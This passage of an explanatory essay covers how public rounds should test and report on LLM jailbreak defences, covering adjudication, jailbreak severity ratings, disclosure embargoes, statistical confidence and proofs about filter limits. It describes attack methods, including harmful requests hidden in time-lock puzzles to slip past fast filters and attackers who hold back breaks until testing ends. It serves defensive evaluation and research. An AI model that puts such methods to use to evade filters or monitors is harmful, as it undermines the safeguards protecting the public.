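Nobody knows the judge's error rates exactly. Suppose organisers estimate them from 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers that people have labelled. The method of Lee and colleagues then gives a 95% confidence interval for the strong defence of zero to about 19%, which is too wide to settle a claim of 15%. Labelling more harmless answers would narrow the interval most, because false alarms cause most of the uncertainty when successes are rare.

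In this example, it would be easier for people to read all 36 flagged answers. They would also need to check a sample of the other 164, two of which are harmful.

### A procedure for adjudication

A round could use the judge model to sort the answers and people to decide the cases that matter:

1. Before the round, organisers publish a rubric stating what an answer to each practice request must contain to count as harmful, with graded examples. They write equally specific rubrics for the hidden requests and release them afterwards. Gibberish and agreement without content don't count.
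2. Two specialists read every answer on which a claimed break depends, along with a random sample of the answers that the judge cleared. They don't know which entry produced an answer, what the judge decided or what the other reader thinks. Organisers mix in answers whose correct grade they already know, and a third specialist settles disagreements.
3. Organisers put the same requests to the model without its defence. If the undefended model can't answer a question either, a poor answer is no evidence that the defence works.
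4. Organisers run the attack again in new conversations on requests that the attacker has not seen, several times for each request.

The third step has a precedent in Anthropic's 2025 demo of its classifiers. The grader, a copy of Claude, compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards to check whether they shared enough detail. According to Anthropic, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one of the eight questions. After checking the records, Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if it had rerun the grader. Organisers should record the grader's refusals separately, since software could easily count them as failed attacks.

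Specialists should also compare the answer with the attacker's prompt. One successful participant in the demo had to give the model parts of the answer to get past the last question. An attacker who already knows those parts learns less from the model than the answer contains.

### Whether only a universal jailbreak should count

Four entries got past all eight questions in the demo, and Anthropic judged one of them to be a universal jailbreak. It called a second borderline, partly because the attacker had supplied parts of one answer and substantially reworked the prompt for some other questions. The other two also obtained detailed answers to every question but didn't qualify as universal. Anthropic offered $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions by any means.

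In a later page on jailbreak severity, Anthropic gives two reasons why universality matters. An attacker can reuse a technique that works on many tasks, and can do so at scale. If causing harm takes several steps, a broad technique is also more likely to help with all of them. The second reason is strong for chemical weapons, because someone who gets help with only three of eight stages still doesn't have a weapon.

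On the day the demo opened, Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, objected that the earlier bounty had counted only universal jailbreaks, since one that worked on some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps. The demo's results support this, because the two entries that didn't qualify got the same eight answers as the winner. A criminal would care more about the answers than about how many different prompts they took. Attackers can also combine partial jailbreaks or look up the missing step elsewhere.

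Cryptographers consider a signature scheme broken if an attacker can forge one signature, even on a meaningless message. Organisers would learn almost nothing from applying an equally strict rule to LLM defences, because attackers eventually get at least one harmful answer from nearly every entry.

Organisers can reasonably require a universal jailbreak for the top prize, but they shouldn't require one to count a defence as broken. They should report the most questions the model answered under any single attack, and how many different questions it answered across all the attacks. If those numbers are three and eight, the defence makes attackers work harder but doesn't keep the information from a persistent attacker.

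A narrow jailbreak can also have large consequences. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of its Mythos model. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had got past its safeguards and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public entirely. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), the AI safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it an alleged narrow jailbreak.

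### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was. When Anthropic restored the model, it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, which Mitchell (2026) reported on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The framework has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

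| Axis | What it measures | What lowers or raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero ends the scoring at CJS-0; four means help at the level of an expert |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks it works on | Zero if it works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack | Higher if the model does more of the work |
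| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential; the maximum if it is public |

Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a severe new flaw in widely used software or the developer had no quick way to fix it.

One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a common piece of software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that let a model find it at that time would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

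This makes the framework useful for deciding how urgently to respond, but not for deciding whether a claim has failed. An attack that drew out every harmful answer Llama 3 8B could give might rate CJS-0, because such a small model gives an attacker little new information. The attack would still refute a claim that attackers succeed on at most 15% of requests. Organisers should therefore report whether the claim failed separately from how severe the attack is.

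The framework covers only cybersecurity. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, has a broader alternative called the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework. It measures how much prohibited content a model produces, on a scale from 0 to 100, and includes this measurement in a combined score out of ten (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a jailbreak is more severe if it works on more models from more companies. The CJS draft has no axis for this, although a jailbreak that works on several companies' models is harder to contain.

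Publishing a jailbreak raises its discoverability score, which can raise its severity rating. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it also lets a developer that grades jailbreaks of its own models hold the rating down by keeping researchers quiet.

### Who may publish a jailbreak

Publishing the attack on HAWK endangered nobody because, according to Anthropic, it affected no production systems. But if someone publishes a description of a jailbreak of a commercial model, anyone who reads it may be able to use the jailbreak until the developer blocks it.

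Developers deal with this risk partly through non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but require participants to sign an NDA. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks without consent, "even resolved ones". Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs the non-profit FAR.AI, accept that some secrecy is necessary but think current agreements go too far.

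Barton-Cooper and Gleave also complain that each developer grades the jailbreaks it receives, often by a rubric outsiders can't see. A developer that advertises how well its models resist attack has a reason to understate a successful jailbreak. And if a jailbreak works on several companies' models, it's unclear whether someone who reports it to one company may tell the others.

Most other companies give researchers no suitable place to send a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Both writers have a stake in this, since FAR.AI tests models for developers and Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks, but the terms they quote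 from the two agreements are specific enough to support their main point.

The best reason for confidentiality is that a premature announcement could help someone cause serious harm. Google also argues that reporting programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Still, a developer could reasonably worry that a published jailbreak would work with small changes after the fix, or would work on a competitor's model. The risk to a competitor's model is a reason to warn the competitor, but these NDAs seem to discourage such warnings.

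Anthropic already has a better arrangement for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The programme, which it opened after the Fable 5 incident, pays nothing but requires no NDA. Researchers may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to cover only harmful answers and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the problem was fixed or a set period had passed, and could inform governments and other affected developers at any time. Developers would publish their rubrics, and an independent expert would hear appeals. If a developer overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

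For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would receive jailbreaks, grade them with one rubric and warn every affected developer at once. Everyone would observe an embargo long enough for a fix, after which the finder could publish and receive a reward. The proposal is modelled on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at the Software Engineering Institute, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. Software researchers traditionally accepted embargoes of a few months, and no single company could suppress a finding indefinitely.

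In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can decline to take part. A clearing house could stop a company from suppressing a report, but it can't make the company fix its model.

### Secrecy in cryptography

Cryptographers face a similar problem when the system under attack is already in use. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of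 the discoveries.

The government apparently asked for more than discretion. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see important findings first. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirms the request but says it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Among other things, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

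The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, welcomes coordination over what to disclose but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography owes much of its strength to open research and hostile scrutiny, and that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field. But HAWK is good evidence for the argument, because a human researcher reached similar results within days of Anthropic's announcement.

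A pause might still give people time to replace vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and critical ones earlier. But one of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If so, foreign researchers could find the same weaknesses before even these two companies have finished.

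Withholding the method is easier to defend than stopping the work, provided that users learn enough to protect themselves. In this case they did, because the government told them to move to post-quantum cryptography. But withholding the method also prevents outside cryptographers from checking how serious the weaknesses are. LLM developers are in a harder position because they have no standard replacement to recommend when a defence fails.

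### A disclosure timetable for a round

A round's organisers could announce failures promptly and withhold the details for a limited time. The periods below are illustrative and start when an attacker reports a break.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The attacker sends the method, prompts and log to the adjudicators, who acknowledge them within two days |
| Day 7 | Organisers warn every developer whose products the attack appears to affect and, if the danger is serious, the relevant government agency |
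| Day 21 | Adjudicators give their verdict, and organisers publish it with the success rate and severity but not the method |
| Day 35 | Last day for the attacker or the designers to appeal to an independent expert |
| Day 90 | The attacker may publish the method in general terms; a developer that is still working on a fix may ask once for another 45 days |
| End of the round | Organisers publish all the verdicts and how long each fix took; approved researchers may see the full prompts, and the harmful answers stay private |

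If the attack affects only a small research model and no commercial product, organisers can publish the method with the verdict on day 21, much as cryptographers publish attacks on undeployed ciphers.

If the attack works on a widely used open-weight model, the 90-day embargo would give companies that run it time to add a filter or switch models. A longer embargo would mostly keep the remaining users from learning that their defence had failed.

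In the illustrative schedule, an attack reported at the end of the first attack period would become public about a month into the second. Organisers would already have the attack's code, so the embargo wouldn't delay their tests of the revised entries.

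## How much confidence surviving a round gives

Some entries will probably remain unbroken at the end of a round, and developers will want to know whether they can rely on them. That depends on how many breakable entries the attackers missed. Bernstein's simple model for estimating this in cryptography also works for LLM defences if the numbers are changed.

### Bernstein's model of late breaks

Bernstein assigns each new cryptographic design a probability p(M) that somebody publishes a break within M months. As M grows, p(M) rises towards a limit, p(∞), the probability that somebody ever will. If a round lasts M months, each design has a probability of

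- p(M) of failing during the round,
- p(∞) − p(M) of surviving the round despite being breakable, and
- 1 − p(∞) of being secure.

The survivors make up 1 − p(M) of the field, so a survivor picked at random is breakable with probability

(p(∞) − p(M)) / (1 − p(M))

Bernstein illustrates this with 1,000 designs, of which 100 are broken within 36 months and 10 more over the next 12 years. At least 10 of the 900 designs that survive the first 36 months are therefore breakable, so the probability that a surviving design is breakable is at least 10/900, or about 1.1%. He finds it odd that cryptographers worry about a 1 in 2^64 chance of a user picking a weak key but do not obviously worry about this risk.

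SIKE and HAWK were both broken late, but the hash function MD5 lasted longer. Its designer conjectured in 1992 that finding two files with the same fingerprint (a collision) would take 2^64 operations, and nobody publicly refuted this for 12 years. By 2010 the malware Flame was exploiting MD5 with a variant of the collision attack that outside researchers had never seen. Flame suggests that Bernstein's model is optimistic in assuming that the public eventually finds every attack a real attacker will.

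Nobody has comparable data for LLM defences, so the next table is hypothetical. In each row, attackers eventually break 90 of 100 entries, but the number they break during the round varies.

| Attackers in the round | Broken during the round | Broken later | Survivors | Minimum chance that a survivor is breakable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 70 | 80 | 88% |
| Good | 80 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Excellent | 88 | 2 | 12 | 17% |

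Before the round, each entry had at least a 90% chance of being breakable. Surviving weak attackers lowers this only to 88%, so survival is almost no evidence of security. Even after a round that eliminated 80 entries, a developer who adopted a survivor would face at least an even chance that someone would later break it.

The formula assumes that organisers pick a survivor at random, but in practice they choose the one they like best. Bernstein considers a contest that picks the fastest unbroken cipher. If fast ciphers are more likely to be broken after the contest ends, this rule makes a bad choice more likely. Organisers of an LLM round would probably favour the survivor that refuses the fewest harmless requests, and could run the same risk if such defences are also the weakest. The formula also treats designs as independent, but many LLM defences share a technique, so one new attack could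 break several survivors at once.

### Why twelve broken defences are not a base rate

The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested are a poor basis for estimating p(M) or for concluding that attackers can break nearly everything. They chose the twelve to cover a wide range of techniques, not as a random sample. Their attacks succeeded between 71% and 100% of the time on most of the twelve, so the number that count as broken depends on the threshold. The study also had no fixed attack period that could serve as M, and teams entering a future round will have read it.

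Even a random sample of twelve would leave a lot of uncertainty. If attackers could break only 78% of all defences, they would still break all twelve in a random sample about 5% of the time. Organisers would have to record what happened to every entry and track the survivors for several years to establish a base rate.

### What a run of failed attacks proves

Medical researchers face a similar problem when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three, which puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk at about 3/n when there are no cases among n patients. This reverses the earlier calculation for repeated tries. After 300 failed attacks, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 1% per attempt. For the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's newest classifiers, none of which drew answers to all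 eight questions, it would be about one success in 66,000.

A low upper limit on the success rate per attempt can still allow many successes over repeated attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. When they asked for one answer to each request, one of their judges, a Qwen3 model, found no harmful answers, which by the rule of three means a rate of at most 6% per answer. When they asked for 100 answers to each request, the same judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. They had not validated the judge, and some of the answers were incoherent. The two results are still consistent, because 100 independent answers at a rate of 6% would almost always include a success.

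The rule also assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but good attackers learn from their failures. After five days of Anthropic's 2025 public demo, the rule would have given a very low limit, but four teams got through in the next two days. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula for independent attempts may not describe adaptive attacks.

Independence is a slightly stronger condition than necessary. The test in Singh's *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) requires only a minimum chance of success on each attempt, given everything that happened before. If that chance is always at least q, the probability of N failures in a row is at most (1 − q)^N, even if the attempts influence one another. So 300 failures in a row are good evidence against the claim that every attempt had at least a 1% chance of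 success, but they are not evidence about better attacks devised later.

Software testers have studied this problem in fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to see whether any cause an error. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, borrows a method from ecologists, who use the number of species they have seen only once to estimate how many they have missed. If f₁ kinds of program behaviour have appeared exactly once in n inputs, the chance that the next input reveals a new kind is about f₁/n. With 10 such behaviours in 2,000 inputs, the chance is 0.5%. Organisers of a round could sort partial breaks by technique and count the techniques that appeared only once. If there were many, attackers would probably have more to find.

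However, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimates of residual risk are systematically and substantially too low when the fuzzer learns from earlier inputs. The chance of finding a given error then rises during the search, which they call adaptive bias. An engineer who trusted the usual estimate might need to test for orders of magnitude longer than expected to reach the intended level of risk. Böhme and colleagues developed estimators that correct for this bias in fuzzers, but correcting for it would be harder when the attackers are people who invent new methods.

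Adaptation doesn't always help an attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an attacking model that could see whether its earlier attempts had worked. Over ten turns it did no better than ten independent repeats of its first turn. The researchers then used AlphaEvolve, an AI system for automated optimisation, to improve the attacker's instructions, which raised the attacker's single-turn success rate from 20% to 26%. The independence formula was adequate for a fixed attacker but would not have predicted this increase.

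Some attackers may also fail on purpose. Singh considers someone who can interfere with an AI agent but does nothing until the agent has passed its test. Suppose that harmful events occur at rate v under attack and p₀ otherwise, that an unattacked system passes with probability at least 1 − γ, and that it then performs H tasks without inspection. The attacker can cause at least

H(v − p₀)(1 − γ)

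extra harmful events on average. With 1,000 tasks, rates of 30% and 1%, and a 95% chance of passing, that is about 276. A longer or stricter test doesn't lower this figure if unattacked systems remain just as likely to pass. In a public round, the equivalent is a participant who finds a break and saves it for later.

Monitoring after the test helps. In one of Singh's experiments, a monitor that could withdraw approval reduced violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, but the agent also completed fewer tasks.

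### How long a result stays valid

AES is still the function that NIST chose in 2000, so each year of failed attacks adds to people's confidence in it. In Bernstein's example, a cipher that is still unbroken after 15 years is a safer choice than one that has lasted only three, because the 10 ciphers that fail late have been broken by then. A language model that its developer replaces every year never builds up such a record.

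The result of a round therefore applies only to the weights, filters and system prompt that the organisers froze. Small changes can matter, as when later training halved the computation needed to attack Tulu3. Rando and colleagues add that companies often update closed models without announcing it, so outsiders can't tell whether an old result still holds. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) offers a statistical guarantee for filters that use a language model as a judge, but warns that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judge can invalidate that too.

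Confidence in a method, such as circuit breakers, has to come from several models, preferably trained by different teams and attacked by different people. One surviving model is weak evidence for the method, since the model may have survived for some other reason. A break can be more informative than a survival. If the attack exploits how the method works, other models that use the method are probably vulnerable too, but they may not be if the attack exploits a misconfigured filter.

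The following rules could decide when to test again. The periods are illustrative.

| What happens | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| The weights, filters, system prompt or available tools change | Repeat all known attacks before release, and enter the new version in the next round |
| Somebody breaks a similar defence with a new kind of attack | Try that attack within a month |
| Attackers gain access to much stronger AI agents | Repeat the automated screening with those agents |
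| The product gains users or uses that the claim did not cover | Write a new claim and hold a new round |
| None of these for 12 months | Treat the result as expired |

The last rule would be unnecessary for a cipher, because cryptanalysts keep attacking a standard without being asked, but people are less likely to keep attacking an LLM from the previous year.

### Whether proof could replace attacks

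Cryptographers can often give a proof, called a reduction, that breaking a scheme would require solving a particular mathematical problem. Judson and Feigenbaum explain that the scheme is then only as secure as the assumption that the problem is hard, which a "stroke of inspiration" could refute. Some reductions hold only in a simplified model, such as one that replaces a hash function with an ideal random function. Cryptographers use this model widely, although they know of contrived schemes that are secure in it and insecure in practice.

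Reductions still have a major advantage over testing each scheme separately. Researchers can study one hard problem for decades, and their failure to solve it is evidence that every scheme based on it is secure. LLM defences have nothing similar, because a reduction would need a formal definition of a successful attack, and nobody has one for harmful text. Rando and colleagues see little hope of building defences on principled foundations while both the attacker's goal and the permitted inputs are so open-ended.

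A more modest kind of proof covers small changes to a prompt. Suppose a detector classifies many copies of a prompt, each with 90% of its tokens hidden at random, and flags the prompt if it classifies at least half of the copies as harmful. Replacing d tokens can change the result for a copy only if at least one of them is visible, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9^d. If the detector classified 95% of the copies as harmful before the change, it will still classify at least 54% as harmful after five tokens are replaced, so it will still flag the prompt. With six replacements, the share could fall below half, and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee is useful only if the detector can recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its tokens.

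Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) derived tighter guarantees of this type in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. For a detector based on GPT-4o that replaced tokens at random, they could guarantee that the verdict would withstand changes to 2.02 tokens on average. For a Llama 3 detector, the average was 6.41 when the attacker could change only a suffix. Both averages are below the 20 tokens that GCG normally uses, and a person can rewrite the whole request.

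Chen and colleagues also attacked several defences with 20-token suffixes. Most of the defences without randomness stopped almost none of the attacks, while the randomised ones appeared to stop 62% to 88%. The researchers suspect that randomness mainly made working suffixes harder to find and did not eliminate them. The proven limits are too low to settle this, so the true robustness of the randomised defences remains unknown.

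SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the responses. Its original guarantee assumed that a jailbreak always fails once k or more of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds and assumes instead that the jailbreak still works with a small probability ε. That is more realistic, but the researchers based it on how the GCG and PAIR attacks behave, so the guarantee would not cover a new attack that tolerated more changes.

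Other proofs concern what defences can't do. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) studied filters that check prompts without access to the model's internals. Their main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. One such puzzle is to square a number t times, keeping only the remainder after each division by n, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

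In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a time-lock puzzle as the key, then hides the puzzle and the ciphertext in the apparently random word choices of an innocent prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and obey it. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one, if time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe.

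The theorem proves that some models can't be protected by this kind of filter, but it doesn't show that any existing model is one of them. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof is contrived, since it searches prompts for hidden puzzles. They reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks, including the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. They also prove a similar result for filters that check a model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. That result matters only when it is hard to tell whether an answer is harmful, which is more likely for a complex business plan than for instructions to build a bomb.

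The theorem implies that no one can prove a fast external filter safe for every possible model, so designers who submit one to a public round need evidence about the model it will protect. The theorem doesn't directly apply to filters that read a model's internal state, as Anthropic's newest classifiers do, but this doesn't prove that such filters work.

### What a report may say after a round

According to Nasr and colleagues, an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A report should therefore describe what attackers tried and what happened, and avoid general words such as "secure". The examples below use the illustrative claim for circuit breakers and an invented result.

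| Supported by the round | Not supported |
|---|---|
| "No attack submitted by 30 November got harmful answers to more than 11% of the hidden requests within one hour of computing per request." | "Attackers succeed at most 11% of the time." |
| "Forty teams had the weights and code for six months. Their logs record 9,000 hours of work." | "The world's best hackers could not break it." |
| "The result applies to version 1.2, with the published filter and system prompt." | "Our models are protected against jailbreaks." |
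| "Circuit breakers have now survived on two models and failed on three." | "Circuit breakers work." |
| "All 5,000 scored attempts failed." | "We are 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,600 future attempts will succeed." |

The report should also explain why testing stopped. Böhme describes a certification scheme for medical devices that specified neither how much fuzzing was enough nor how much risk was acceptable. Individual testers decided both, mostly from experience, so a buyer couldn't tell from the certificate how thorough the search had been.

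Developers will want to quote a good result in their advertising. Organisers could let them use the round's name only with approved wording, the version number and an expiry date, and withdraw that permission if somebody breaks the defence.
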